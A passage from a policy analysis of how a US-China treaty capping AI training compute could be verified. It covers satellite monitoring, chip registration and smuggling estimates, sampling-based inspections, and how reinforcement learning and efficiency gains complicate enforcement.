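The two governments would also find it hard to agree on a fair limit. Judging by the public figures for 2025, a ban on training runs larger than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations would stop the largest American developers from scaling up, but would leave Alibaba room for a run 33 times as large as its biggest. Washington would see this as helping China to catch up. If both countries instead cut their computing power by half, the United States would keep its sevenfold advantage, and Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. A workable deal would probably have to involve a trade, such as Chinese acceptance of inspections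 in return for looser American chip controls.

### What inspectors could verify

Large data centres are the easiest thing to verify. They need a lot of electricity and cooling, and satellites can photograph their construction. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. The 1972 missile treaty also relied on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's.

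Whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run depends mainly on its size. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. In 90 days, it would do

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

A run as large as Grok 4's would occupy about 160,000 H100s for 90 days and draw about 225 megawatts, as much as a large industrial plant, so it would be very hard to hide at a single site. DeepSeek V4 Pro's main run took about 10²⁵ operations, which would need only 3,200 H100s and 4.5 megawatts over the same period and would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. Under a treaty, the largest American-style runs could therefore be easier to detect than the efficient ones in which Chinese developers specialise.

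Inspectors could also count chips, because only a few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. New chips could be registered at the factory and followed to their owners. Existing chips would be harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips were smuggled into China through 2025, and the difference is enough for eight training runs the size of Grok 4's. To give an honest count, China would have to declare chips that its companies obtained in violation of American law, so it would probably want an amnesty first.

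Inside a declared data centre, inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips were doing forbidden work and the inspectors checked k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the chips were being used for forbidden work, checking 60 would expose the violation 95% of the time. This assumes that inspectors can recognise the forbidden work and that nobody has time to stop that work before they arrive.

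Reinforcement learning makes it difficult to recognize when a model is being trained. During this kind of training, a model spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does when it serves customers, so the two can look similar from outside in their use of chips and electricity. A developer could claim to be serving customers while it was training a more dangerous model. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to see training records or check whether the model's weights were changing, which is the information each country most wants to keep from the other's spies.

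A limit on compute would also weaken as training methods improved. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, then after a year a cap fixed at 5 × 10²⁶ operations would permit a model that would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ to train with today's methods. Negotiators would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady. Inspectors cannot count improvements in training methods, which developers can send across a border in a short message.

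The two countries would also struggle to verify promises about how developers use finished models. Satellites could not detect whether a company had waited 14 days before using a model for research, and a company could break that promise with a few thousand chips. Enforcing the wait between countries would require each to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories, with access that Anthropic has so far given to only a handful of people from an American nonprofit.

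Detecting cheating quickly matters as much as detecting it reliably. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a country that cheats keeps whatever lead it builds before its rival notices. If safety research advanced half as fast as unrestrained capability, and inspectors took six months to discover a secret project, the cheating country would gain three months on its rival, roughly the entire American lead by Raschka's measure.
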